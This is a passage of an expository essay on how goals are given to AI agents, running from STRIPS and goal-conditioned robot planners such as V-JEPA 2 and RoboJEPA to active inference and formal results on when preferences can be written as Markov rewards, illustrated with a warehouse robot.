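A theoretical essay, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, makes this separation formal. It starts from the standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, removes the reward function and the discount factor, and adds the agent's internal states. The resulting model describes how actions change the world and what the agent then observes. The essay then adds a utility function over states of the environment, observations, actions or internal states. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe cares about the environment, even if it sees the universe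 only through a computer screen. A video game agent that values the sight of a high score cares about an observation. The essay also shows that a designer can use the removed reward function, with its discount, as the agent's utility function without changing which behaviour is best. The agent then applies this function to the states it predicts instead of waiting to receive a reward.

Comparing two routes is easy, but five possible moves at each of ten steps give almost ten million courses of action. Practical planners therefore sample some of the possibilities, look only a few steps ahead, or use a value function learned from earlier feedback to score the situations where their search stops.

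### Goals as conditions

The oldest planners in AI chose actions without using utilities. In STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 for a mobile robot called Shakey, the goal was a condition that had to become true. Its world model listed facts and described each action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. Picking up parcel 12, for example, requires the robot to be at the parcel's shelf with an empty gripper. It adds "the robot holds parcel 12" and deletes "the gripper is empty" and "parcel 12 is on the shelf".

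A planner of this kind can work backwards from the goal. "Parcel 12 is in the depot" becomes true if the robot puts the parcel down there, which requires the robot to be at the depot and holding the parcel. To hold it, the robot must pick it up, and to do that it must drive to the shelf. Reversing the chain gives the plan: drive to the shelf, pick up the parcel, drive to the depot, put it down. If the owner asks for parcel 13 instead, the planner can use the same action descriptions to make a new plan.

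Classical planning, which grew from STRIPS, assumes in its basic form that the result of every action is certain, so it can't represent the risk on the loading bay. Later planners added probabilities and looked for the plan most likely to satisfy the condition. If the condition is "the parcel is in the depot, intact", such a planner takes the long route, which has a 0.95 probability of success, against 0.80 for the short one. If the condition is "the parcel is in the depot, intact and on time", it takes the short route, because its probability of success is still 0.80 and the long route's is 0. The owner can't use either condition to say that a late parcel is worth 70 per cent of a punctual one. To say that, the owner has to assign numbers to outcomes, which turns the condition into a utility function.

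### Goals as inputs to a learned policy

A policy can also take a goal as input, alongside the latest observation. Such a **goal-conditioned policy**, $\pi(o, g)$, returns different actions for the goals "depot" and "charging bay", even when the camera image $o$ is the same. It need not predict or compare anything when it runs, because training has already built the connection between goals and actions into its parameters.

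Training a policy to reach many goals seems to require many successful runs for each goal, which an untrained policy rarely produces. **Hindsight relabelling**, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, addresses this by changing a run's goal after the run ends. Suppose a robot sets out for aisle 7 and ends up in aisle 4. The run failed at its original goal but is still an example of how to reach aisle 4, so the training procedure replaces "aisle 7" with "aisle 4" in the record and learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the relabelled run earns the reward for reaching aisle 4. A simpler variant uses no reward and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led to the place the run reached.

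In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used the simpler variant to train a system to compare with their own planner. They took Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot trajectories, and trained it further on DROID, a set of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. From each recording they picked a random segment and used an image up to 20 time steps later as the goal. Octo learned to produce the actions in between. When it runs, it receives a photograph of the desired result and no reward.

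A policy that imitates relabelled runs will often take the worse route at the fork. Suppose the robot's logs contain equal numbers of runs on the two routes, and the goal is an intact parcel in the depot. 80 per cent of the short runs and 95 per cent of the long runs reached that goal, and relabelling gives the policy only those runs to imitate. It therefore takes the short route in 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 per cent, of cases, whereas a planner that maximises the chance of reaching the same goal always takes the long route. The successful runs don't include how often the same actions failed, so a method that also learns from the failures can do better.

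### LeCun's intrinsic cost

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture in which the agent measures its own "discomfort" and tries to keep it low over the long run. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. The cost module computes the discomfort as a single number. Perception estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and a short-term memory stores these states with their costs. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

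The cost module has two parts. The **intrinsic cost** is hard-wired and can't be trained. It measures the immediate cost of a state, such as one in which the robot is damaged or has broken a behavioural constraint. The **critic** is trainable and predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow later. At the fork, turning left and turning right have the same intrinsic cost, because nothing has broken yet. The world model may predict only the next few metres, so the critic has to predict the later cost of crossing the loading bay, where robots carrying antiques tend to break them. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action and plans again.

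The agent does the evaluation itself, so it needs no outside reward to choose an action. It still improves through evaluation, because the critic learns from the record of past intrinsic costs.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objects that the proposal leaves out the hardest part. He quotes everything specific that LeCun's paper says about the intrinsic cost. LeCun lists possible ingredients, including pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure at the joy of nearby humans, and insists that the module be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. He also lets the configurator modulate the module to produce different behaviour at different times, so the weight of each drive can vary even though the module is "immutable". LeCun doesn't explain how to compute something like "joy in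 nearby humans" from a camera image.

To fill the gap, Byrnes considers training a network to reproduce people's ratings of video frames for joy, praise and pain, then freezing it inside the intrinsic cost. He thinks the frozen network may rate scenes wrongly when they are unlike those people rated, and the critic may mispredict the cost of plans unlike those the agent has tried. Planning makes both problems worse, because the actor searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost and so tends to find plans whose predicted cost is too low.

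Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 6.8 on average, so the actor will pick that plan and expect a much better result than it will get. Replanning after every action limits the damage when the agent can see that things are going worse than predicted and can still turn back. It doesn't help if the agent drops the antique in its first action, or if the error is in the intrinsic cost itself, since the agent would then find nothing wrong. Byrnes doesn't claim that a suitable intrinsic cost is impossible, since humans evidently have innate drives towards kindness. But he argues that nobody yet knows what code to write for it, and that a design which relies on the intrinsic cost to keep an AI system under control needs an answer to that question.

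### Planning towards a photograph

Researchers at Meta have since used related methods to build robots with a much simpler cost, the difference between the predicted scene and a photograph of the finished task. Assran and colleagues first trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned to turn images into lists of numbers, called features, and to predict the features of missing parts of a video rather than their pixels. They then trained a second network, the world model, on fewer than 62 hours of DROID recordings to predict how a robot arm's actions would change the features. They used no rewards, task labels or information about whether the person operating the arm had succeeded.

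To give the robot a goal, an experimenter supplies a photograph, for example of the gripper closed around a cup. If $z_g$ stands for the features of the photograph and $\hat z_T$ for the predicted features after $T$ actions, the robot looks for the actions that minimise

$$\left\lVert \hat z_T(a_1, \dots, a_T) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. It samples many candidate action sequences at random, predicts the result of each, keeps the best few and samples again near those. After several rounds it carries out the first action, takes a new picture and starts over. In one timed comparison the planner looked just one action ahead, with 800 samples in each of ten rounds, and took 16 seconds per action.

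Assran and colleagues compared the planner with the version of Octo described above, using robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. The success rates below are averages across the two laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
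| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Both systems received their goals as images, and neither received a reward while it worked. The comparison therefore gives some support to planning over a learned reflex, although the systems also differ in their networks and training data. The world model's design also mattered. A planner based on Cosmos, a video-generation model, needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

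The pick-and-place results depended on two intermediate photographs, which the experimenters supplied along with the final one. The robot switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore already done the long-range planning. The researchers explain that planning far ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate over long sequences and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

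*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate photographs and gave each planner a single image of the final state. Its world models, which varied in size, were trained on about 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded at 67 per cent of grasps, 50 per cent of lifts and 27 per cent of pick-and-place attempts. The model half its size succeeded at 60, 30 and 21 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of V-JEPA 2, because the tasks, cameras and goals differ, but planning a whole pick-and-place task from one photograph still seems unreliable.

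Their simulated tests show why a final photograph is harder to use. In one, a kitchen appliance stood between the arm and its target, so the arm had to move away from the target before it could reach it. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters typically left the arm stuck on the wrong side. At first, larger models did not do consistently better, because they had been trained to predict only two steps from their own earlier predictions. When the researchers extended this to ten steps, in a last phase of training that also used sharper images, success rose steadily with training computation. In another test, the arm had to push an object and return to where it started. The arm looks the same at the beginning and the end, so the planner must identify pushing the object as the way to make the scene match the photograph. No model succeeded until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic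 operations.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) shows that better predictions can help an agent reach the same goal more often. It planned robot arm movements towards up to two successive goal images in a manipulation environment called REALM. A planner using V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's network, succeeded in 35.2 per cent of attempts. Replacing only its prediction network raised this to 58.3 per cent, a gain of 23.1 percentage points with the same image features and the same measure of distance to the goal. The full system, which represents a scene as a set of objects, reached 86.1 per cent.

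The features also have to contain the information the task depends on. If they don't distinguish an open gripper from a closed one, a planner can make the distance to the goal very small without grasping anything. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their features to reflect the robot's physical position and motion. This improved planning on all four benchmark tasks, with success rates of 100 per cent on TwoRoom, 98 per cent on PushT and 87 per cent on OGBench-Cube.

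None of these robots could solve the warehouse owner's problem at the fork as described above. A photograph of an intact parcel in the depot doesn't show how bad a broken one would be. RoboJEPA's world model also makes a single prediction for each sequence of actions, so it can't represent an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of ruin. LeCun's proposal called for world models that can represent several possible futures. A planner needs both such a model and a measure of how good or bad each outcome is before it can weigh a small risk of disaster against a delay.

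### Preferring some observations to others

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, describes a goal as a probability distribution over observations. The agent gives high probability to observations it prefers, such as a normal body temperature, and acts to make its observations match. The quantity it minimises when it plans is the **expected free energy**. For a course of action $a$, a common way to write it is

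$$G(a) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\left[\ln P(o \mid C)\right]}_{\text{preference cost}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\left[D_{KL}\big(Q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big)\right]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

Here $Q$ stands for the agent's predictions and beliefs, $o$ for what it would observe and $s$ for the hidden state of the world. $P(o \mid C)$ is the preferred distribution, where $C$ stands for the agent's preferences. The preference cost is high when the agent expects observations that have a low probability under this distribution. The information gain measures how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs about the hidden state, and is zero if the agent already knows what it would learn. The agent takes the course of action with the lowest $G$.

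Making each outcome's probability proportional to $e^{U}$ turns the original utilities at the fork into a preferred distribution, with probabilities of 0.47 for an on-time parcel, 0.35 for a late one and 0.17 for a ruined one. Suppose the robot will see the parcel's condition on arrival, and the long route might also pass a window that shows whether a second depot is open. The robot thinks the depot is equally likely to be open or closed and has no preference between the two.

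| Course of action | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Long route | 1.08 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Long route past the window | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| A guaranteed on-time delivery | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The robot takes the short route unless the window is present, in which case it takes the long route even if it will never use the second depot. A robot that maximises expected utility would do this only if the information were expected to improve a later decision by enough to make up for the detour.

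The last line of the table is stranger because the robot would turn down a guaranteed on-time delivery in favour of the risky short route. When the robot can see the outcome perfectly, minimising $G$ means matching the preferred distribution, which gives ruined parcels a share of 17 per cent. A designer can prevent this by making the preferences sharper. If all the utilities are ten times as large, the guaranteed delivery has an expected free energy of 0.05, the short route 1.55 and the long route past the window 2.51. Multiplying utilities by ten would not change the choices of an expected-utility maximiser, but in active inference the scale of the utilities determines how much the agent will give up for information.

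### Is a preferred distribution just a reward?

For the preference cost alone, $\ln P(o \mid C)$ is effectively a reward. In the warehouse example, it equals the utility of the outcome minus a constant of about 1.75, so ranking courses of action by preference cost gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of theories of motivation, likewise describes Friston's broader free energy principle as including an extrinsic reward term that heavily penalises the agent for straying from its target distribution.

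Defenders of active inference can point out that the information gain depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens. Looking through the window is worth 0.69 to a robot that doesn't know whether the second depot is open, and nothing to one that does. The sceptic can answer that if beliefs count as part of the agent's state, a reward function could give 0.69 for resolving that uncertainty. This also works, so the mathematics alone doesn't separate active inference from reward as a ranking of outcomes.

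Even if we call the preference a reward, the robot still computes both terms in advance from its own predictions, as LeCun's agent does with its intrinsic cost. It receives no reward signal when it looks through the window or puts down the parcel. The objection therefore refutes the claim that active inference does away with evaluation, but it doesn't show that the agent must receive a reward before it can act.

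### The dark room

Another objection is to the idea that an agent should minimise surprise. An agent with only that aim could find a dark, silent room and stay there, because everything that happens there is easy to predict. Animals don't normally do this, and a warehouse robot that did it would be useless.

Friston and other defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what kind of creature the agent is. An animal "expects", in the theory's sense, to be fed and warm, so the hunger caused by a long stay in a dark room would be surprising. Suppose the robot's camera distinguishes 100 kinds of image, one of them black. If the preferred distribution gives black images a probability of 0.0001, every step in the dark has a surprise of 9.2 relative to that distribution. If it gives all images the same probability, every step has a surprise of 4.6, in the light or the dark, so the dark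 room has no advantage.

This answers the objection, but only because "expecting" food no longer means predicting it. A starving animal may predict accurately that it won't eat today. The distribution that keeps it out of the dark room describes what it needs or wants, so minimising surprise explains the behaviour only when combined with those preferences. If a designer gave black images a probability of 0.5 and divided the rest equally among the other 99, the surprise would be 0.7 for a step in the dark and 5.3 for a step in the light, and the robot would be right, by its own standard, to stay in the dark.

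Information gain also gives the robot a reason to leave the dark room. If it already knows the room, it learns nothing by staying, but the unexplored aisles can still change its beliefs, so it will leave if it prefers all images equally. This motive fades once the robot has learned all it can about the warehouse. With the strong preference for black images, the robot would leave only if the aisles offered more than 4.6 units of information at every step. Curiosity can therefore delay a retreat to the dark room, but the robot's long-run behavior depends on its preferences.

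### Goals given in words

A language-model agent can receive its goal as a sentence. Suppose the warehouse owner describes the two routes to such an agent and writes, "Take this parcel to the depot. A delay is fine, but it must not break." A competent agent should choose the long route. If the owner instead writes, "It is worthless if it arrives late," the agent should choose the short one. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and no reward arrives between the instruction and the action.

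Formally, the model is a goal-conditioned policy, and the instruction is its goal input. The model may also plan by writing out the options and their likely results before it issues a command. This written reasoning partly replaces the separate world model and utility function of a classical planner, although the command may not follow from the reasoning.

Reward may still have produced the ability to follow the instruction, as with the coding agents in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, which work from a written specification. The same model should write different programs when given different specifications. Past reward helps explain why it can write any of these programs, but it writes a particular one because of the specification it has now.

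Training also limits which words can serve as goals. Zholus and colleagues compared their planner with robot policies that take written instructions. One of these policies, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 53 per cent of its pick-and-place attempts but in none of its attempts to lift an object, which should be easier. The researchers suspect that the verb "lift" was too rare in the DROID recordings it was trained on. Their own planner, which received a photograph instead of written instructions, lifted the object half the time. They warn that the comparison is loose because the systems were trained differently. Still, the result illustrates how a policy can be able to make most of the movements a task requires and yet fail to connect them with the word for that task.

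An instruction can also fail to specify the important trade-off. "Deliver the parcel quickly and safely" doesn't determine which route to take at the fork, because the better route depends on whether a ruined parcel counts as worse than −0.9. The agent will still choose a route, and its choice will reflect a weighting it learned in training, possibly from reward. If the owner wants to control that choice, the instruction has to state how much delay is acceptable to avoid a given risk of breakage.

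## Can every goal be written as a reward?

We can give the warehouse robot a goal using a sentence, a photograph or a utility function. Many researchers in reinforcement learning believe that a reward function could always replace these. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated this belief in 2004 as the **reward hypothesis**. According to the hypothesis, we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of reward, a single number that an agent receives at each step.

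In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues made a different claim, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim is about where abilities such as perception and language come from, and it doesn't depend on whether every goal has a matching reward. Maximising reward might not be enough to produce those abilities even if every goal had one, while the pursuit of a single demanding reward might produce them all even if some goals had none. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set this claim aside and ask what a goal must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold.

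### Matching one policy or the whole ranking

Many behaviours are easy to write as rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer who wants a particular policy can give the agent a reward of +1 whenever it takes the action that policy would take, and −1 otherwise. The desired policy then earns the highest possible return, but the reward only restates the policy, as Dewey's utility function does for the twitching robot.

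Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies, including the bad ones, as the designer does. Their reason is that a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to favour the right one among the imperfect policies the algorithm does find. Suppose two reward functions both rank punctual delivery first, but one of them ranks a ruined parcel above a late one. A robot that never manages to be punctual will behave very differently depending on which reward function it is trained with.

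### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The stricter test needs an account of the designer's preferences. The classic one comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s stated four axioms for preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a route that delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.8 and ruins it otherwise.

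Completeness rules out the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. Transitivity requires an owner who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, to like A at least as much as C. An agent that breaks this rule may be vulnerable to a money pump. Continuity requires that if the owner ranks a punctual parcel above a late one and a late one above a ruined one, some gamble between punctual and ruined is exactly as good as a late parcel for certain. Independence requires a preference to stay the same when the same third possibility is mixed equally into both options. For example, an owner who prefers a late parcel to a ruined one must also prefer a coin toss between late and lost to a coin toss between ruined and lost.

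Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries in the same order as the preferences do. Continuity guarantees the break-even gambles we use to assign utilities, such as the 0.8 for five parcels, and independence lets us average those utilities. An outcome in this theorem can be anything, including a complete history of what the robot observed and did.

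### Paying out a utility in instalments

Once there is a utility function $u$ over histories, rewards follow almost at once. Bowling and colleagues pay the agent, after each step $t$, the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history $h$ so far:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the step $t$. When we add up the rewards for a whole shift, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, so the total is the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. Expected total reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as expected utility.

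Suppose the customer for parcel 12 paid before the customer for parcel 13, and the owner wants the robot to deliver in that order. The owner assigns 2 to a shift that delivers 12 and then 13, 1 to a shift with the reverse order, 1 to a shift that delivers only 12, and 0 to one that delivers only 13 or nothing. To match these values, the robot must receive 1 for delivering parcel 12, and 1 for delivering parcel 13 if it has already delivered parcel 12 but 0 if it hasn't. A sensor that reacts only to the parcel in front of it therefore can't determine the right reward for parcel 13. In general the reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent and a bounded observer may both be unable to compute it.

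In *Utility versus Reward function*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong examines how far reward and utility functions are equivalent. He lets the reward depend on the whole history, and the utility on the state of the world, including parts that the agent never observes. If the agent knows how many steps it will take, every reward function has a utility function that leads to the same policies, and vice versa. To turn a utility function into a reward function, he sets the reward for each step to the change in expected utility, assuming the agent follows a fixed default policy from then on.

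If the interaction never ends, this conversion can fail. Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if it never leaves a fire door open and 0 if it ever does, and the default policy eventually leaves the door open. Expected utility under the default policy is then 0 after every history, so every reward is 0, and the robot has no reason to prefer a policy that always shuts the door. A default policy that always shuts the door fixes this example, because the robot then loses 1 the first time it leaves the door open. But if future rewards are discounted, the penalty must be larger the later the mistake comes, without limit. Armstrong also assumes an agent that calculates every expected value exactly, which no real agent does. He suggests that in practice utility functions are most useful to a designer who knows which final outcomes are ideal, and reward functions to one who knows which next moves are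 best.

### Rewards for the latest step only

The standard reward in reinforcement learning is a **Markov reward**, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be written with one exactly when they satisfy a fifth axiom as well as the other four. They call it temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for every step $t$ and any two continuations $A$ and $B$,

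$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $t$ but not on $A$ or $B$. An earlier step may make the difference between two continuations matter less. It must shrink all such differences by the same factor, and it can never reverse one.

The axiom is stated only in terms of preferences. A coin toss illustrates it when $\gamma(t)$ is 1. Suppose $t$ is a wait at the lift, $A$ is the delivery of ten parcels, worth 10, and $B$ is the delivery of five, worth 5. In one lottery, heads means a wait and then ten parcels, and tails means five parcels with no wait. In the other, heads means a wait and then five parcels, and tails means ten with no wait. Across its two outcomes, each lottery has one wait, one delivery of ten and one of five, so an owner who counts every wait as a loss of 1 should be indifferent between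 them. Their average values, (9 + 5)/2 and (4 + 10)/2, are both 7.

If a wait instead halves the value of whatever follows, the two lotteries are worth 5 and 6.25, so the owner prefers to have the wait before the smaller delivery. The axiom can still hold, with $\gamma(t)$ = 0.5. The owner must then be indifferent between the lotteries when the branch with the wait has a probability of $1/(1+\gamma)$, or two thirds, and both are worth 5 at that probability.

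When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history takes the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the discounted return, except that the discount may differ from step to step. A step that ends the shift can have a discount of 0 while ordinary steps have 0.99 or 1. The preferences determine both the discounts and the rewards, except for the unit of reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already derived nearly the same formula from memorylessness, an axiom that is easier to state. It says that putting the same step before two continuations never changes which is better. In their formula, the discount can exceed 1, so later events may count for more than earlier ones.

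### The same side at both doors

Some simple goals fail the fifth axiom. Suppose the robot passes through an east door and then a west door on every trip, and can keep left or right at each. The owner wants it to keep to the same side at both doors but doesn't mind which. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for keeping left and right at the east door, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the rewards at the west door, after any discounting.

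| Policy (east, west) | Acceptable? | Return from a Markov reward | If each "left" earns 1 | If repeating the first side earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | $x_L + y_L$ | 2 | 1 |
| Right, right | Yes | $x_R + y_R$ | 0 | 1 |
| Left, right | No | $x_L + y_R$ | 1 | 0 |
| Right, left | No | $x_R + y_L$ | 1 | 0 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger. So no choice of the four rewards expresses the task.

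After keeping left at the east door, the robot should prefer left at the west door, and after keeping right it should prefer right. The earlier step reverses the later preference, which temporal γ-indifference rules out. These preferences satisfy the other four axioms, because a utility of 1 for matching sides and 0 for different sides ranks every lottery.

Adding one bit of memory to the state solves this problem. If the state at the west door includes the side the robot took at the east door, the designer can give a reward of 1 for repeating that side and 0 for switching, as in the last column. This reward depends only on the latest step, because the state now contains what matters about the past. Whether a goal has a Markov reward therefore depends on what the state includes. A defender of the reward hypothesis can always add more of the history to the state, but the number of possible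 histories grows exponentially with their length, which makes learning harder.

### How often do Markov rewards fail?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives a two-state example of the opposite task, in which the agent must use each of two actions exactly once. The same arithmetic shows that no Markov reward can express it. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each kind, it proves that some environments and tasks have no Markov reward that works. Letting the designer choose the discount factor doesn't solve the problem.

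Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate this theorem as the claim that every finite environment has such a task. This claim goes further than the original proof and is false for an environment with a single state. In that environment, a policy is one action repeated forever, so the designer can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

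The paper also describes a task that no reward can express because it prescribes an action in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce exactly the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues therefore exclude such tasks by assumption.

The answer also depends on whether the acceptable policies must all be optimal or only better than the unacceptable ones. If the owner of the two doors forbids only "right, right", no Markov reward can make the other three policies tie for the highest return, because if those three have equal returns, the fourth has the same return. But a reward of 1 for each "left" gives returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which ranks all three acceptable policies above the forbidden one.

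When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm can find it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm treats the reward for each state and action as an unknown and compares each acceptable policy with policies that differ from it in one action. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist. The method may need rewards of any size. If the designer can use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

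The researchers ran this algorithm on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore occur beyond a few contrived puzzles, but these results don't show how often a designer would meet one, because people rarely want a random collection of policies.

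In another experiment, an agent had to cross a 4-by-3 grid that contained a goal square and a fire square, and it slipped sideways with probability 0.35. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and computed a reward that expressed this choice. An agent trained on that reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, quickly learned one of the two policies. An agent trained on the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire came close to these policies but didn't fully match them. The comparison favours the computed reward because the researchers used their knowledge of the right policies to design it.

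### Values that cannot be compared

A reward function implies a comparison between any two outcomes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some goals may not allow such comparisons. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether anyone can weigh happiness against justice, and add the everyday example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Someone who finds two such things incomparable violates the completeness axiom, as did the owner of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

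Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh answer by defining "goals and purposes" as rational preferences, under which any two behaviours can be compared. This protects the hypothesis by narrowing its scope. A more practical answer is that a robot has to do something, so its designer may as well choose a reward that agrees with every comparison people are willing to make. The robot will then act acceptably by those comparisons, but the reward also ranks options that nobody compared. If it gives the walk 5.1 and the breakfast 5.0, the robot will always choose the walk, and its behaviour will look like a considered preference.

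### Several objectives

Suppose the owner cares about both parcels and breakages. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if it is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those rewards. A single Markov reward therefore can't capture many natural rules, such as avoiding breakages first and counting parcels only to break ties, or maximising whichever objective is doing worst.

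The rule that puts breakages first violates continuity. Under this rule, ten parcels with no breakages are better than five with none, which are better than five with one. Any gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes has some chance of a breakage. However small that chance is, the gamble is worse than a certain five parcels with no breakages, so there is no break-even point. In practice, a weighted sum can often give the same ranking as the strict rule. Suppose the robot chooses from a fixed list of routes, none of which delivers more than ten parcels, and the expected breakages of any two routes are either equal or at least 0.01 apart. A penalty of 1,001 parcels per breakage then ranks the routes as the strict rule does. Skalse and Abate's theorem still applies once the robot can mix routes at random, because the differences in expected breakages can then be arbitrarily small.

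A limit on expected breakages violates independence. Suppose the owner wants as many parcels delivered as possible, with at most one expected breakage per shift. A fast plan delivers ten parcels with two breakages, and a careful plan delivers five with none. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers the careful one. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays idle. The fast plan then has five expected parcels and one expected breakage, which is within the limit, while the careful plan has only 2.5 expected parcels. The owner now prefers the fast plan, even though both plans were mixed with the same chance of an idle shift.

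Bowling and colleagues reply that such an owner is inconsistent over time. Before the toss, the owner wants the robot to use the fast plan if the coin lands heads. Once it lands heads, the idle shift is no longer possible and the fast plan exceeds the limit, so the owner wants the careful plan. The owner's preference about what to do after heads depends on what could have happened after tails. This seems a fair criticism of an owner who cares about the breakages that actually happen. That owner can limit the actual number in each shift by giving a very low utility to any shift with more than one breakage. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and they can be written as a Markov reward if the state includes a running count of breakages.

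*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the debate to animals. It grants that having many drives doesn't by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and if the weights change with the circumstances, the circumstances can be included in the state. It locates the difficulty in drives that act as minimum requirements, which can violate independence and continuity just as the owner's limit does. This objection has force when the requirement applies to an expected quantity. It has less force for an animal that dies when its actual water runs out, a case that resembles the owner with the running count.

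### Objectives with different discounts

Even the sum of two objectives can lack a Markov reward if one of them discounts the future more steeply. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing twice first. The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

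Each objective satisfies temporal γ-indifference, but the sum does not, because a day's delay shrinks differences in play by one factor and differences in work by another. Pitis proves more generally that if the objectives may have different discounts, no Markov reward can combine them while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, consistency over time, and the rule that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is.

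Pitis also shows that the agent can avoid this problem by remembering one extra number for each objective. After the first day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9, the same weights the agent gave the second day when it made the plan. On the second day, working for ever is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent works. However, the first day's preferences then govern all later days. Pitis finds this unattractive for a system that serves several generations of people, and proposes letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually.

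### Attitudes to risk

Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Whether this preference conflicts with the reward hypothesis depends on the reason for it.

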